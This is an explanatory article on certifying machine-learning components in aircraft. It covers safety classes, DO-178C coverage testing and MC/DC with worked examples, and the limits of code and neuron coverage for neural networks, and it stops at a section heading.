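# Certifying Machine-Learning Components in Aircraft: Coverage Testing and Statistical Evidence

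## How aircraft systems are approved and what a neural network changes

To certify an aircraft, a government authority examines its design and decides whether it meets the safety rules. Much of a modern airliner's equipment runs on software, which engineers normally get approved by writing down what it must do, testing it against those requirements, and measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. This method is poorly suited to machine-learning components, which are parts of an aircraft system whose behaviour comes from example data rather than steps a programmer wrote. These components are usually neural networks. For example, a network that finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera can go through the same tests and coverage measurements and still put the runway in the wrong place in an image nobody tested. Most proposals for dealing with this problem are statistical.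 They try to infer how the network will perform in flight from how often it erred on a sample of test images.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the airworthiness rules of the United States and certifies aircraft designs against them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same for the European Union. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes recommended practices, including ones for developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety. EUROCAE, a European body, develops technical standards for aviation equipment, often jointly with SAE or with RTCA, the American body that publishes the airborne software standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). None of these standards is law. A manufacturer can rely on one once a regulator accepts it as a means of compliance, a method of showing that a design meets a rule, but may also propose a different method.

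### Severity and probability

The main US rule on the systems of large aeroplanes is 25.1309. The official guide to complying with it is the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), whose categories match EASA's. The analysis covers failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft, together with their effects on people, caused by one or more failures or errors. An example is an autopilot steering towards the wrong point on final approach. Analysts sort failure conditions into five classes by severity, and the class limits how often the condition may occur.

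| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
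| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Each probability is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole life of every aeroplane of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, so a condition that just meets the catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has roughly a 9% chance of occurring even once. This agrees with the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that the condition is not expected to occur during the life of the type.

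The 10⁻⁹ figure dates from the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority was setting requirements for Concorde. The authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gave systems an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aeroplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

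The FAA describes these values as guidelines for hazards that can be controlled statistically, not as accident-rate goals. It will not accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail on any flight.

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) gives looser targets for small aeroplanes. For the lightest class, typically aeroplanes with one piston engine and weighing up to 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg), the target for each catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The target tightens by a factor of ten at each of the three classes above, reaching 10⁻⁹ for commuter aeroplanes. The derivation follows the same method as Concorde's, but assumes one fatal accident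 per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, a tenth of such accidents caused by systems, and ten catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane. The target for a runway-finding camera could therefore be a thousand times less strict on a light aircraft than on an airliner.

### From severity to a design assurance level

Probability targets suit parts that wear out or break, but not design mistakes. The FAA notes that engineers traditionally caught design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems because nobody can determine all of their states or run that many tests. Developers of these systems instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities that gives confidence that they have found and corrected their errors. The activities must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences.

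The design assurance level (DAL) grades that rigour from A to E. SAE documents use the term "development assurance level", and DO-178C uses "software level" for software. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five grades to the five severity classes. DO-178C requires the most extensive evidence for level A software, including the most demanding measure of structural coverage, and none for level E software.

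Two SAE recommended practices describe how a manufacturer determines the level. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment. EUROCAE publishes ARP4754B as ED-79B. SAE International issued the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) in June, so users evidently still find parts of ARP4754B hard to apply.

The safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the system's functions, work out what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong result, and classify those effects by severity. For a runway-finding camera, losing the runway position with a warning to the crew is one failure condition, and giving a wrong position with no warning is another, probably worse. Engineers then draw a fault tree, which traces a failure condition down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They enter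 hardware failure rates at the bottom of the tree. If two independent channels each have a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰.

That multiplication is valid only for channels that fail independently, so engineers also run a common mode analysis to look for shared causes. A software error is a clear example, because two channels that run the same program contain the same error, and an input that makes one fail will make the other fail too. The safety process therefore handles software by assigning it a level, which DASA, the Australian military aviation regulator, ties to the worst credible failure condition.

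A component's assurance level depends on how it is used, not on its technology. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, shows this with a hypothetical system similar to the runway example, in which a camera and a neural network find and classify the signs beside runways and taxiways. The paper considers three uses of the same network. If the system only reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a failure has a minor effect and the level is D. If it warns the crew at a "do not enter" sign and then applies the brakes, the level is C. If it guides an aircraft with no pilot, the level is B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

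### Why software has no failure rate

The table does not show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, because a DO-178C level is not a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard on this point: developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Safety analysts therefore cannot put a level into a fault tree as if it were a hardware failure rate. The level instead provides what the standard's statement of purpose describes, which is software that performs its intended function with a "level of confidence in safety" that meets the airworthiness requirements. An FAA report on the reasoning behind DO-178C reproduces this statement.

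DO-178C (2011) also discusses software reliability models, which predict a failure rate from things like the structure of the code or the number of defects found so far. The committee declined to give guidance on them because the methods available at the time "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", but it did not prohibit them. The contents list of the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) includes reliability models under alternative methods, along with exhaustive input testing and service history.

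A practical reason for the reluctance is the amount of testing required. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, estimated that statistically valid random testing can demonstrate failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands, and that testing to 10⁻⁹ would take 114,000 years (a billion hours). IEC 61508, the general safety standard for industrial electronic systems, is more favorable to statistical testing, but its annex calls for 4.6 billion failure-free hours to support its highest grade with 99% confidence.

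Researchers also disagree about whether software failures form a random process. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood have argued that they do, since nobody knows when an input that triggers an error will arrive. Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual models assume every run has the same chance of success, which is not true of real programs. A program with a 16-bit counter may run perfectly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February may run for 35,000 hours without trouble and then fail.

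These objections do not apply equally to neural networks. The example of the counter depends on memory, and the sign reader that Dmitriev and colleagues built keeps none from one image to the next. The leap-year example depends on a condition missing from the trial, and a network is at least as vulnerable to that problem as ordinary software. For example, a runway finder's perfect record in summer is little evidence that it will work in snow.

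### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large formula. For a camera, the numbers that go in are the colour values of the pixels. The numbers that come out might be a score for whether a runway is present and the positions of its corners. In between are layers of simple units, or nodes. Each node multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

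output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA's guidance, concentrates on networks in which numbers flow only from input to output, as they do in the runway finder.

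A training program sets the network's weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. In supervised learning, engineers collect images and label each one with the right answer. Starting from random weights, the program compares the network's output with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this comparison and adjustment over the whole collection many times.

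Engineers divide the labelled images into three sets. The program uses the training set to adjust the network's weights. Engineers use the validation set to choose settings that training does not fix, such as the number of layers or the length of training. They use the test set to evaluate the finished network. This evaluation is reliable only if nobody has used the test set to make earlier choices, because a network selected for doing well on certain images tends to score higher on them than it would on new ones.

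The sign reader shows how easily test data can influence development. Dmitriev and colleagues generated 500 labelled images with a flight simulator set at four airports, and assigned 55% to training, 15% to validation and 30% to testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from videos of taxiing aircraft. The network reached an average precision above 99% on the validation images. They enlarged the simulated collection in steps, from 100 images to the final 500, until the network reached the precision they wanted on the test images. This matters little in a demonstration of a method, but in an application for approval it would weaken the test result, because the stopping point depended on the test score.

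When training ends, engineers fix the weights to produce a frozen model. In flight, the frozen model only performs inference, which means running on new images. The FAA distinguishes such "learned" systems from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. It has given learning systems low priority because nobody can qualify each new version in advance. If a manufacturer retrains a learned system on data from service, the new version needs its own safety assurance.

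Freezing a network's weights after training fixes its design but does not connect the network to its requirements. In conventional development, engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones and record a link at every step, down to the code. The FAA points out that training breaks those links, because a network may have thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic that an engineer cannot trace to any higher requirement. For this reason, the agency considers existing software guidance inadequate for learned functions. EASA calls its approach to the problem learning assurance, and a joint EUROCAE and SAE group has been developing a machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019.

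### Two meanings of "deterministic"

A frozen neural network can be fully deterministic, in the ordinary engineering sense that the same input always gives the same output, although critics of neural networks in aviation often claim otherwise. Inference is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so the same image gives the same runway corners. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, but engineers can fix the order. Training is random because the program draws its starting weights and shuffles the images by chance. Two training runs on the same data will usually produce different networks, and the manufacturer installs one of them.

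People also use "deterministic" to mean that engineers can say in advance what a system will do across its whole range of inputs, and that its behaviour will be correct. A frozen network lacks this property. The sign reader's input images are only 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, but with 256 brightness levels per colour, the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits. No test campaign covers a noticeable fraction of them. Ordinary software also has untested inputs, but an engineer can work out what should happen from the requirement and what will happen from the code. An engineer cannot work out what a network will do by reading its weights.

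The FAA's roadmap refers to "fixed and deterministic algorithms" in one place and the "stochastic nature of AI" in another. The network's calculation is deterministic, but evaluating it involves statistics because nobody knows which images it will receive in flight or which of them it will get wrong.

Two frames a fraction of a second apart look identical to a pilot but differ in thousands of pixel values, so the network may find the runway in one and miss it in the other. A frozen network that misses the runway in a frame will miss it every time that frame is replayed, although the error looks like chance. Its error rate is thus the share of images from real flights on which it is wrong. This rate depends on the flights as much as on the weights, and the same network may have a much higher error rate in rain at dusk than on clear afternoons.

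## How coverage-based testing works in conventional avionics software

Because a software level has no associated failure rate, engineers need another way to judge when they have tested a program enough. NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) treats structural coverage as one measure of whether testing is complete. The tutorial describes DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, but DO-178C kept the same coverage measures at the same levels.

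### From a requirement to a line of code

The software that raises an airliner's ground spoilers is a convenient example. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown and destroy its lift, putting the aeroplane's weight on the wheels so the brakes can grip. They must not rise in flight. The rule below for raising them is a simplified version of the one on early Airbus A320s.

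Development starts with system requirements, which cover hardware as well as software. One might be that the spoilers must rise soon after landing and never in the air. Software engineers use these to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do but not how. In this example, the software must raise the spoilers if both main landing-gear legs carry at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. Low-level requirements add the design, such as which sensor readings to use, how often to read them and how to combine them. They must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code without further information. A compiler then translates the source code into object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs.

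Some requirements first appear when engineers turn system requirements into software. For example, a sensor might flicker when a wheel bounces, so a designer decides that the software should ignore any signal shorter than a tenth of a second. No system requirement mentions this rule, so DO-178C calls it a derived requirement. The engineers must record it and pass it to the people doing the safety assessment, because the delay it adds may look harmless in the software but matter on a short runway.

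Engineers can follow the recorded links between the levels in both directions, from the 72-knot rule to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and from any line of code to the requirement that justifies it.

### Tests that come from the requirements

Testers write test cases from the requirements and work out the correct output before running the program. Normal cases use ordinary inputs, such as a landing with both legs loaded. Boundary cases use values on and around a threshold. Robustness cases use inputs that should not occur, such as a negative wheel speed or a lost sensor signal, to check that the program still responds safely.

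Hayhurst and colleagues show why boundary cases matter, using an output that must switch on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 produce both outcomes and satisfy even the strictest coverage measure in the standard, but code with 10,000 mistyped for 2,500 would pass both. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 would expose the mistake.

Writing tests from the code would often be easier, but such tests do not count. The standard's committee gave two reasons in an answer that the tutorial reprints. A tester who works from the code tends to take whatever the code does as the expected result, so a wrong program passes. The tester also cannot notice a requirement that nobody implemented, because there is no code for it.

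After writing the tests, the team checks that every requirement has at least one, but parts of the program may still be untested. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)* (Chilenski, 2001), a Boeing engineer's report for the FAA, illustrates this with a program that decides whether three lengths form an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle. The requirements call for first checking whether the lengths can form a triangle at all, and one programmer might follow that order. Another might sort the lengths by type first and then check validity separately for each type. Both programs can be correct, but tests designed around the order in the requirements may never reach some of the second program's validity checks.

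### What each level demands

To measure structural coverage, a tool adds probes to a copy of the program to record which parts run. Testers run the requirements-based tests on both the copy and the original and compare the results to check that the probes have not changed the program's behaviour. The required coverage depends on the software's level.

| Level | Requirements that the tests must cover | Structural coverage that the tests must reach |
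|---|---|---|
| A | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | High-level | None |

At levels A to C, the team must also show that the tests exercised the ways components pass data and control to each other.

The spoiler rule shows how the three measures differ. Let A mean that the left leg carries enough weight, B that the right leg does, and C that the wheels are turning fast enough. The spoilers rise if (A and B) or C. Each letter is a condition that is either true (1) or false (0), and the whole expression is a decision. In test 110, both legs carry enough weight but the wheels are turning too slowly.

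Statement coverage means that every statement in the program has run at least once. If the program contains only this decision and an instruction to raise the spoilers when it is true, the single test 110 is enough. However, this test would miss the error if the programmer typed "A or B" by mistake, because the spoilers would still rise. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the testing expert Glenford Myers, who wrote that statement coverage is so weak that it is "generally considered useless".

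Decision coverage means every decision has come out both true and false during testing. The tests 110 and 010 achieve this, since the first raises the spoilers and the second does not. A program that checked only the left leg would pass both tests.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to make every condition both true and false, and to show each condition changing the outcome on its own. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) is an early account of the measure.

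### MC/DC worked through

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, and four of them are enough for MC/DC.

| A (left leg) | B (right leg) | C (wheel speed) | Spoilers rise | One of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | |

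- **A:** 110 and 010 differ only in the left leg, and the spoilers rise in 110 but not in 010.
- **B:** 110 and 100 differ only in the right leg, and the spoilers rise in 110 but not in 100.
- **C:** 100 and 101 differ only in wheel speed, and the spoilers rise in 101 but not in 100.

Test 110 belongs to the pairs for both A and B, and test 100 to the pairs for both B and C, so four tests can make up three pairs. A decision with *n* conditions usually needs *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Chilenski collected 20,256 logical expressions from the level A software of five aircraft units, and two of them had between 36 and 76 conditions. Trying every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, but MC/DC needs 37 tests. But about 81% of the expressions had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision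 coverage.

The four tests do not prove that the programmer wrote the decision correctly. Suppose the code has misplaced brackets and reads A and (B or C), so that fast wheels raise the spoilers only when the left leg is loaded. This code passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. Replacing 101 with 011 would still satisfy MC/DC and would expose the error, because the wrong code keeps the spoilers down in that case.

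The strict definition in DO-178B, which changes one condition while holding all the others fixed, cannot work when a condition appears twice. In (A and B) or (A and C), changing the first A also changes the second. Chilenski recommended a looser form called masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change as long as they cannot affect the outcome. In the spoiler example, the pair 100 and 011 counts for C, because "A and B" is false in both tests. Chilenski found that masking gives engineers many more ways to reach full coverage with tests written from requirements. For expressions with six conditions, the average number of smallest possible test sets rose from about 10 to about 790. DO-178C later widened the definition to allow masking.

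Coverage of the source code does not guarantee coverage of the object code, because a compiler may turn one line of source into several instructions with branches of their own. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing author Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the object code. At level A, engineers must therefore check any object code they cannot trace directly to the source.

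### What a coverage gap reveals

If the tests leave some code unexercised, engineers have to find out why. Often a requirement covers that code, but nobody tested the requirement thoroughly enough. In that case the tester writes another test, again from the requirement.

Sometimes the missing item is a requirement. In the spoiler example, a programmer might have added the rule about ignoring short signals without recording it, so the testers didn't know to check it. Chilenski considered undocumented decisions like this the most common problem he had seen. The team has to write the missing requirement, assess its effect on safety and then test it.

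The code may also be dead, meaning that no input can make it run. Dead code is usually left over from an earlier version, and engineers remove it. Deactivated code is included on purpose but does not run on this aircraft, for example because it supports equipment that only another airline ordered. Engineers keep it but must show that it cannot run by accident.

The most worrying possibility is an unintended function, code that can run in flight and does something nobody asked for. Requirements-based tests are poor at finding such code because no requirement describes it. The committee behind the standard introduced structural coverage analysis largely for this reason.

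Investigating a coverage gap can also expose an ordinary coding mistake that every test has missed. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a decision that should be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer types B instead of A. Four tests that reviewers have accepted as adequate, with ABC set to 001, 100, 110 and 111, all give the expected answers. They would achieve MC/DC on correct code but not on the faulty code, because there the decision is always false when B is false, regardless of C. An engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the wrong letter.

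### Why the method suits hand-written logic

Structural coverage works as a check because the structure of a conventional program reflects its designers' choices. In Chilenski's account, somebody wrote each statement because they thought the system needed to do something, and each decision because they thought two situations needed different treatment. If no test makes a decision evaluate to false, the tests have not covered a situation that a designer considered important.

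Programs also tend to treat similar inputs alike. A landing at 120 knots with both legs loaded runs through the same lines of code as one at 125 knots, so a correct result for one is some evidence about the other. It is not conclusive, as the counter that fails on its 65,536th run shows. But to treat two landings differently, a programmer normally has to write a decision that separates them, and engineers can see that decision, trace it to a requirement and test both sides. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) accordingly considers the standard's coverage measures effective for the control flow of traditional programs, the order in which their statements run.

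### How well coverage finds faults

MC/DC has a reputation for being expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers said the requirement was difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. Whether it is worth the money depends partly on how many faults it helps engineers find.

Chilenski calculated the chance that a set of tests would detect a wrongly coded decision. A decision with *N* conditions has 2ᴺ combinations of inputs, and each combination can give true or false, so there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ possible decisions, or 256 for three conditions. Each test fixes the result for one combination. MC/DC's four tests leave four combinations untested, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 decisions would pass, and 15 of those are wrong. The probability of detecting an error is therefore 1 − 15/256, or about 94%.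 It is about 75% for the two tests of decision coverage and about 50% for the single test of statement coverage. In this model, the probability for MC/DC never falls below about 94% and approaches 100% as the number of conditions increases.

These percentages reflect the number of tests more than the value of MC/DC. As Chilenski acknowledged, any four different tests of a three-condition decision would also score 94%, and he did not know whether tests chosen for MC/DC would find more real errors than the same number chosen at random. The model also assumes that every wrong decision is equally likely, but programmers make some mistakes much more often than others. Misplaced brackets, an easy mistake to make, are one of the 15 errors that the four spoiler tests miss.

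Later experiments tested whole programs. For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing at random from each program's existing tests. They planted small errors in the programs and counted how many each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, those with higher coverage were only slightly to moderately better at finding errors, and stricter coverage measures were no better than statement coverage at predicting how well a suite found errors. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), by Yiqun Chen, Holmes and colleagues, argued that experimenters should not hold the number of tests fixed in this way. The objection has some force, because in practice coverage targets make engineers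 write more tests.

In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gregory Gay and colleagues compared tool-generated tests designed to reach coverage targets with equally large sets of random tests, using seven example systems of the kind DO-178C is meant for. The random tests often found as many faults, and sometimes more. Coverage was more useful when applied after the tests were generated. Subsets of random tests chosen to reach the coverage target found up to 13.5% more faults than tests generated to reach it directly. This supports the order of work in DO-178C, where testers write tests from requirements and measure coverage only afterwards. It also suggests that a manufacturer who uses a tool to fill in the missing coverage loses much of the benefit of that order.

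How a programmer structures the code also affects how well MC/DC tests find faults. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2014) found in a study of avionics systems that tests reaching MC/DC on code with long, complex decisions caught more faults than tests reaching it on equivalent code with the decisions split into short steps. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the decision (B or C) and D needs four tests. If the programmer instead stores the result of "B or C" on one line and combines it with D on the next, three tests achieve MC/DC on both lines, with B, C and D set to 101, 010 and 001. The only test in which C is true has D false, so C never affects the final output. All three tests would still give the right final output if the programmer had left C out. Because the split version needs fewer tests, developers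 have a financial incentive to write code in a form that makes coverage less informative.

The experiments relied mostly on planted errors, and none measured accidents or faults in certified aircraft. They do show that 100% coverage is weak evidence of a good set of tests, but a gap in coverage is a definite sign that something is missing. Chilenski similarly argued that coverage is mainly useful for improving the development process, not for finding errors in the product.

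### When the requirement is wrong

Every step so far compares the program with its requirements, so none of them can show that the requirements are right. DO-178C starts from the system requirements and leaves the engineers responsible for the whole system to decide whether those requirements suit the aeroplane. If the engineers overlook a situation, the programmers will probably overlook it too, and the coverage report will show no gap because there is no code for that situation.

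On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with its right wheels touching down first. The left leg came down about nine seconds later, and until then the wheels slid on the water without spinning up. The software worked as specified and kept the spoilers down because neither half of the rule was true. The aeroplane ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. Polish investigators blamed decisions by the crew but also cited design features that limited the use of the brakes. Test 010 represents roughly the same situation, with weight on the right leg only and slow wheels, and its expected result is that the spoilers stay down.

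## Why code coverage reveals little about a neural network

A neural network on an aircraft's computer consists of inference code, which does the arithmetic, and weights, which are numbers produced by training that the code reads as data. Engineers can test and cover the inference code like any other avionics software. But the same code could run a network that finds runways or one that reads taxiway signs, so full coverage of it reveals very little about whether either network works.

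### What coverage measures in the inference code

For a simple network, the inference code amounts to a few lines:

```
for each layer
    for each unit in the layer
        sum = the unit's bias
        for each input of the unit
            sum = sum + weight × input
        if sum < 0 then sum = 0
        the unit's output = sum
```

Apart from the loops, this program makes one decision, which is whether a sum is negative. The decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage. One image normally covers both outcomes, because some of the network's thousands of units will have negative sums and others positive ones. The coverage tool would then report 100% at every level, even if all the weights were random numbers.

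*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering controllers for cars and malware detectors. For each network, ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of the Python code. *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from AVSI, an aerospace research consortium whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, argues that such a figure does not measure the network. It compares using code coverage this way to judging an operating system by the coverage of the hypervisor, the program that hosts it.

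The inference code still needs coverage testing, because it can contain ordinary mistakes, such as a loop that stops one input too early or a sum too large for the variable that stores it. It also has requirements a programmer can follow, because it implements the network's formula. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, therefore leaves the inference code to traditional methods.

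### Showing that the code preserves the trained model

Training usually takes place on large computers, but the aircraft's processor may use fewer digits or add numbers in a different order. Engineers therefore have to show that the installed program behaves like the trained model, which is called semantics preservation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, based on work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

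Suppose the installed program's error must never exceed *R*, and the trained model's largest error on the test data is *E*. The installed program's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between their outputs. If that difference stays below *R* − *E*, the program also meets the limit on the test data.

One of the team's models estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on 4,288 test samples was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, leaving a margin of about 0.44. The designers had also set limits on other accuracy measures, and the strictest allowed the outputs to differ by at most 0.008. On an embedded processor, the largest difference was 0.0000007. Coarser arithmetic increased the difference to 0.003 with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which was acceptable, and to 0.02 with 12-bit integers, which was not.

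The comparison needs only the outputs of the two programs, so engineers can run it on any number of unlabelled inputs. However, Valot and colleagues ran it on the test samples and did not prove that the margin holds for every input, which they left to future work. Their result is good evidence that the installed program matches the model. Even a complete proof would show only that the aircraft has the trained network, including its mistakes.

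### Weights without requirements

Conventional code has low-level requirements that explain it. A runway finder might have a high-level requirement to locate the runway's corners to within a few pixels, but no lower-level requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 and not 0.41, because training produced that number by reducing errors on examples. AVSI notes that engineers can extract every weight and connection from a network, but that a list of them does not describe the intended behaviour. They cannot trace the weights and connections back to the requirements, so they cannot use traceability to show that the network contains no unintended function.

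A manufacturer could not close the gap by declaring the weights to be the low-level requirements, even though they are detailed enough to write the program from. Tests derived from the weights would compare the network with itself and always pass. DO-178C's committee rejected tests written from the code because of the same weakness.

Another possibility is to treat the training data as the requirements. AVSI agrees that the data plays this role in practice but does not consider it an adequate substitute for a specification, because the data may be incomplete and nobody can guarantee that it represents the inputs the network will receive. But a specification would be hard to write for recognising a pedestrian or a car, which are AVSI's examples, or a runway in haze.

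### A small network with full coverage and a large error

Suppose a component must output the absolute value of a number *x* between −2 and 2, written |*x*|, with an error of no more than 0.15. A trained network with three units computes

relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) + 10·relu(*x* − 1.9)

where relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*) is the step in the inference code that replaces negative sums with zero. The first two terms add up to exactly |*x*|. The third term is zero until *x* reaches 1.9 and then rises steeply. Training could leave such a term behind if none of the examples came close to 2.

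| *x* | First term | Second term | Third term | Output | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| 1.91 | 1.91 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.01 | 1.91 | Pass |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Fail |

The tests at −1 and 1.91 switch every unit both on and off, and both pass. The test at −1 alone gives full MC/DC of the inference code, because the three sums are −1, 1 and −2.9. Yet the output is wrong whenever *x* is above 1.915, which is about 2% of the range. Even 100 tests at random points have a 12% chance of missing the error.

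A programmer coding the same behaviour by hand would need a line like "if *x* > 1.9, add 10 × (*x* − 1.9)". Tests at −1 and 1 would leave that line unexecuted, and the coverage report would show a gap. The engineers would look for the requirement behind the line, find none and remove it. In the network, the behaviour comes from two numbers in a table, 1.9 and 10, which the inference code processes like all the others. A tool that tracked individual units could report that the third one had never switched on, and a tester could then add the test at 1.91. But a coverage gap is useful because it leads engineers to ask which requirement the code implements, and that question has no answer for a trained unit.

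Ordinary boundary testing would catch this error, because the requirement gives the limits −2 and 2 and a tester would try both. Camera images have no such short list of limits to try. Each of the sign reader's small images has 49,152 numbers, and setting each to its lowest or highest value gives 2 to the power 49,152 images, nearly all of which look like noise that no camera would produce. The boundaries that matter to a pilot, such as the thickest fog in which the runway is still visible, are not limits on any single pixel, so engineers have to define them as operating conditions.

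The network also has internal boundaries, like the one at 1.9 where the third unit switches on. But one image classifier in the DeepXplore study has 94,059 units, and a tester working from the requirements could not identify the points where they switch.

### Counting the units that tests activate

Researchers have tried to apply coverage to the network itself. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which treats units ("neurons") as the equivalent of program statements:

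neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds a threshold *t* in at least one test ÷ all units

They reasoned that each unit tends to detect a different feature of the input, so a unit that no test activates represents an untested rule. The ten inputs that covered all the Python code activated at most about a third of the units in any network, and only 0.3% in the largest.

Their tool, DeepXplore, uses this measure to create tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an ordinary input in small steps until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate unused units. Disagreement suggests an error without anyone having to label the input. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left in a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, when the tool darkened the image slightly.

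The tool found hundreds or thousands of such disagreements in every network. In three experiments on handwritten digits, making neuron coverage a goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements found by between 10% and 14%. The altered images were more varied, though, and the researchers argue that variety matters more than the number of disagreements because many of them have the same underlying cause.

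The result also depends heavily on the threshold. With *t* at 0.75, all 10,000 images in the digit test set together activated between 58% and 84% of the units, depending on the network. But Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that a few training inputs can achieve 100% coverage. Two are enough for the |*x*| network when *t* is zero. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding wrong behaviour in unusual cases even after tests had reached 100% neuron coverage.

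Other measures are based on how strongly the tests activate each unit. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a set of them called DeepGauge. One divides the range of outputs that a unit produced during training into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another records whether the tests push the unit's output outside that range.

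The |*x*| network shows the limits of both. If the training data had extended to 2, the third unit's range would run from 0 to 0.1. A tester who divided that range into ten equal sections and tested each one would need an input above 1.99, which would expose the error. But training on that data would probably have removed the error. If the data stopped at 1.91, the sections would cover only inputs up to 1.91, where the output is within tolerance. An input of 1.912 would be enough to test beyond the range, and the network passes there with an error of 0.12.

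### An MC/DC for layers of units

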